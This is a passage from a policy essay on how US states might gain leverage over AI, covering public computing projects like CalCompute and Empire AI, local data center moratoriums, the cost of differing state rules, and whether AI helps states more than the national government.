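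A state could depend less on private suppliers if it owned some of the computers that run AI. California's SB 53, the 2025 law on advanced AI, called for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing center for research that benefits the public. The state then left the project out of its 2026 budget. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026) reports that an independent group formed the planning consortium itself, with the approval of the state's Government Operations Agency. The project has asked for donations on Manifund, a charitable funding site, to pay for the report that the law requires by January 1, 2027. In June, Governor Newsom announced that state agencies could get Claude, an AI made by the private company Anthropic, at half price.

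The agency still wants CalCompute, and in November it recommended a publicly owned center where independent researchers could test advanced models. The center would be funded by a surcharge on the fees developers pay to outside verifiers. It might catch a developer that had quietly changed a model to please a president, which no county could do alone.

New York is much further along. Its $500 million Empire AI consortium runs a $40 million computer, Beta, at the University at Buffalo. According to the university's *Empire AI Beta now fully online* (2026), Beta has 11 times the training capacity of the consortium's first machine, and more than 300 research projects were waiting to use it in August. The university then expected the permanent site to be complete by the end of 2027. The university's *Breaking ground on Empire AI’s permanent home* (2026) reports that by the November groundbreaking,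 it expected the site to start operating in late summer 2028.

Empire AI is big for a university project and tiny for the AI industry. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or about

$10,000 million ÷ 92 days ≈ $109 million a day

At that rate the company would spend the equivalent of Empire AI's $500 million in less than five days, and the price of Beta in about nine hours. The new building will provide up to 15 megawatts of computing power, according to Buffalo Rising's *Local Contractors Wanted for $74.5 Million Empire AI Project at UB* (2026). A one-gigawatt data center has about 67 times as much, and Epoch AI puts its up-front cost at $38 billion. The gap will probably grow, since Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion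 on compute* (2026).

These comparisons would matter most if New York wanted to train a rival to Claude. Running a good model takes far less computing power. If a food-aid office handled 2,000 applications a day, and an open-weight model read and wrote 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each, the model would process 1 billion tokens a day. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, the office would pay $2,000 a day, or $500,000 over 250 working days, which any state can afford. But Empire AI serves academic researchers, so New York would still have to build or rent computers for its own agencies.

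An open-weight model on a state's own machines is the best protection against a cutoff like the one in June, but the state would have to accept an older model. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open model six to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability.

Public colleges may be among the first to try their own AI. The California Community Colleges have asked the state for $21 million next year to develop a more independent AI network, according to KQED's *Why California’s Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers*. That is about $10 for each of their roughly 2 million students, and the colleges say it is a fraction of what commercial products cost. The University of California is considering something similar, though it has just signed another deal to give students ChatGPT.

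Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, doubted that plans of this kind would save much. He was writing about a national proposal, but his objections also apply to states: skilled AI staff are expensive, and governments can't build these systems without private companies. Empire AI's computer, for example, runs on Nvidia chips. But a state that buys chips takes less risk than one that rents a model, because the chips keep working if the seller stops cooperating.

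### Land, power and permits

Control over where data centers go can give a state leverage that better software alone does not. Local governments usually control land use, and states regulate water, retail electricity and most power lines.

In 2026 many local governments began to refuse data centers. *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), by the law firm McGuireWoods, counts more than 100 local governments that had adopted bans or restrictions by August, and estimates that they blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects. Counts with a narrower scope are lower. The National League of Cities found 76 local governments that had tried to pause or ban data centers, most of them successfully, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026).

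New York became the first state to impose a data center moratorium. The bill its legislature passed covered projects above 20 megawatts for one year, according to CRE Daily's *Fourteen States Debate Data Center Bans Amid Local Pushback*. That threshold would exempt Empire AI's own building. Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers* reports that Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium in April. By October, 41 measures to ban or restrict data centers had reached the ballot in eight states, according to *Voters will decide on 41 data center ballot measures amid rising backlash* (Merino, 2026).

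The national government has done little to override these refusals. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up national permits, but that does not help a developer who lacks a local one. In August 2026 he wrote that communities which reject data centers will end up "backwards and poor." Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) cites the Telecommunications Act of 1996 as a precedent for stronger national action. That act lets a town influence where a cell tower goes but not keep mobile service out altogether.

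Congress could pass a similar law for data centers, but it seems to be moving the other way. The House has passed a bill that would make state regulators consider charging data centers for the cost of the electricity they use (News From The States, *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck*, 2026). In November, some leading House Democrats called for a national moratorium (News From The States, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House energy committee, firmly opposes a pause (Patteson and Merino, in *Daily on Energy*, 2026), but his party loses its majority in January.

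A refusal is worth only as much as it costs to build somewhere else. If the next-best site added 3 percent to the cost of a $38 billion data center, the county with the best site could ask for at most

0.03 × $38 billion = $1.14 billion

That would pay for many fire stations, but the figure falls to zero if a neighboring county offers an equally good site. Texas and Mississippi both want these projects, and Texas limits what its counties can refuse. When activists in Brazoria County tried to stop one, a county judge said, "We cannot stop this project. We do not have the tools." Texas has roughly as much power over its counties as France has over its regions, so it can remove their leverage with an ordinary law.

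The industry's investment in AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. The $64 billion of blocked or delayed projects is about 6 percent of that, so local refusals have probably moved more data centers than they have prevented. The national government also has its own land, and in 2025 the Energy Department chose sites in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina for private data centers. Local zoning has less force there, though new power lines would usually still need state approval.

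*AI Needs a Grange* (Lehrer and de Quesada Covey, 2026) offers a nineteenth-century farmers' movement as a model for communities that want a say over AI. In the 1870s the Grange and its allies got several Midwestern states to limit what railroads and grain warehouses could charge. A railroad, like a finished data center, could not relocate to avoid such rules. The Supreme Court upheld these laws in 1877. In 1886 it ruled that states could not set rates for journeys across state lines, but the states had helped show the country that those rates should be regulated, and Congress created a national regulator the next year.

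So far, localities have mostly bargained over electricity bills, water, noise and tax money. This bargaining protects a community's freedom to govern itself. To protect people from a national tyrant, states would have to demand limits on how the national government uses the data centers they allow, and no state seems to have tried.

### The cost of fifty sets of rules

AI could weaken the argument that state laws should be overridden because companies spend too much complying with different ones. Suppose a small company pays $20,000 per state to learn the rules and file reports, or $1 million for all fifty. A single national rule would save it $980,000. If AI agents cut these costs by 90%, the company would pay $100,000 for all fifty states, and a national rule would save it only $98,000.

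But legal work is only part of the cost. *Which States Will Win the AI Race?* objects that developers do not train one model for Colorado and another for California. The objection is fair for rules on how companies build a model, although a company can often satisfy every state by meeting the strictest rule. It is weaker for rules on what a model tells users, because a company can cheaply give the same model different instructions in different states. The cost stays high where laws contradict each other, as some rules on age checks and personal data do. AI can't help a company obey both laws in those cases, though it can find the conflict quickly.

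Cheaper compliance may also lead to more rules. Legislators can use AI to draft bills as easily as companies can use it to read them. Even in 2025, legislators introduced more than 200 bills on data centers alone.

Rubenstein, in *Federalism & Algorithms*, defends state AI laws without assuming that they will become cheap to follow. He points out that the Constitution does not require regulation to be efficient, and that a uniform national policy would need an agreement about goals that Americans have not reached. Some of his opponents don't rely on cost either. The American Mind argues that "50 clashing regulatory experiments" would hold the country back against China. *Risks of State-Led AI Governance in a Federal Policy Vacuum* (Grillaert and two coauthors, 2025) warns that states may be poorly equipped to resist pressure from AI companies. AI does not answer the argument about China.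 It might help states resist lobbying a little, since a legislator with two aides could use it to check a company's claims without asking another company.

### Whether states would gain more than Washington

Federal, state and local governments can all buy AI, so the balance of power between them depends on who gains more from it. For some tasks, extra computing power soon stops helping, since a benefits decision can't be improved once it is correct. Suppose a county handles 20 percent of such tasks well and a national agency handles 80 percent, and AI fixes half of each one's failures. The county rises to 60 percent and the agency to 90, so the county goes from doing a quarter as well as the agency to two thirds as well.

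Other tasks are contests in which more effort keeps helping, such as breaking into computer systems and defending them. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. A state with 50 analysts facing a national agency with 500 has a chance of

50 ÷ 550 ≈ 9 percent

If the state adds 1,000 AI agents, each as good as an analyst, and the agency adds 100,000, the state's chance becomes

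1,050 ÷ (1,050 + 100,500) ≈ 1 percent

even though the state has 21 times the capacity it started with.

These numbers are invented, but they give a rough idea of where to expect each result. AI should narrow the gap between the states and the national government in everyday administration, and probably in court, where judges limit how much each side can file. It should widen the gap in surveillance and hacking, where the national government has more computers, more records and a single chain of command. States could partly close that gap by sharing computers and engineers, much as California, Oregon and Washington already pool health advice.

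Becoming more competent can even reduce a state's leverage, because software that replaces its caseworkers could also let a national agency run food aid without the state. A state's power over data center permits doesn't have this weakness, because the national government can't replace land and electricity with software, though it can look for them in another state.

A stronger state could also oppress its own residents more effectively. Carlos Juárez's intelligence service kept secret files on about one in twenty people in his province, and AI agents could allow a state government to keep files on all its residents.
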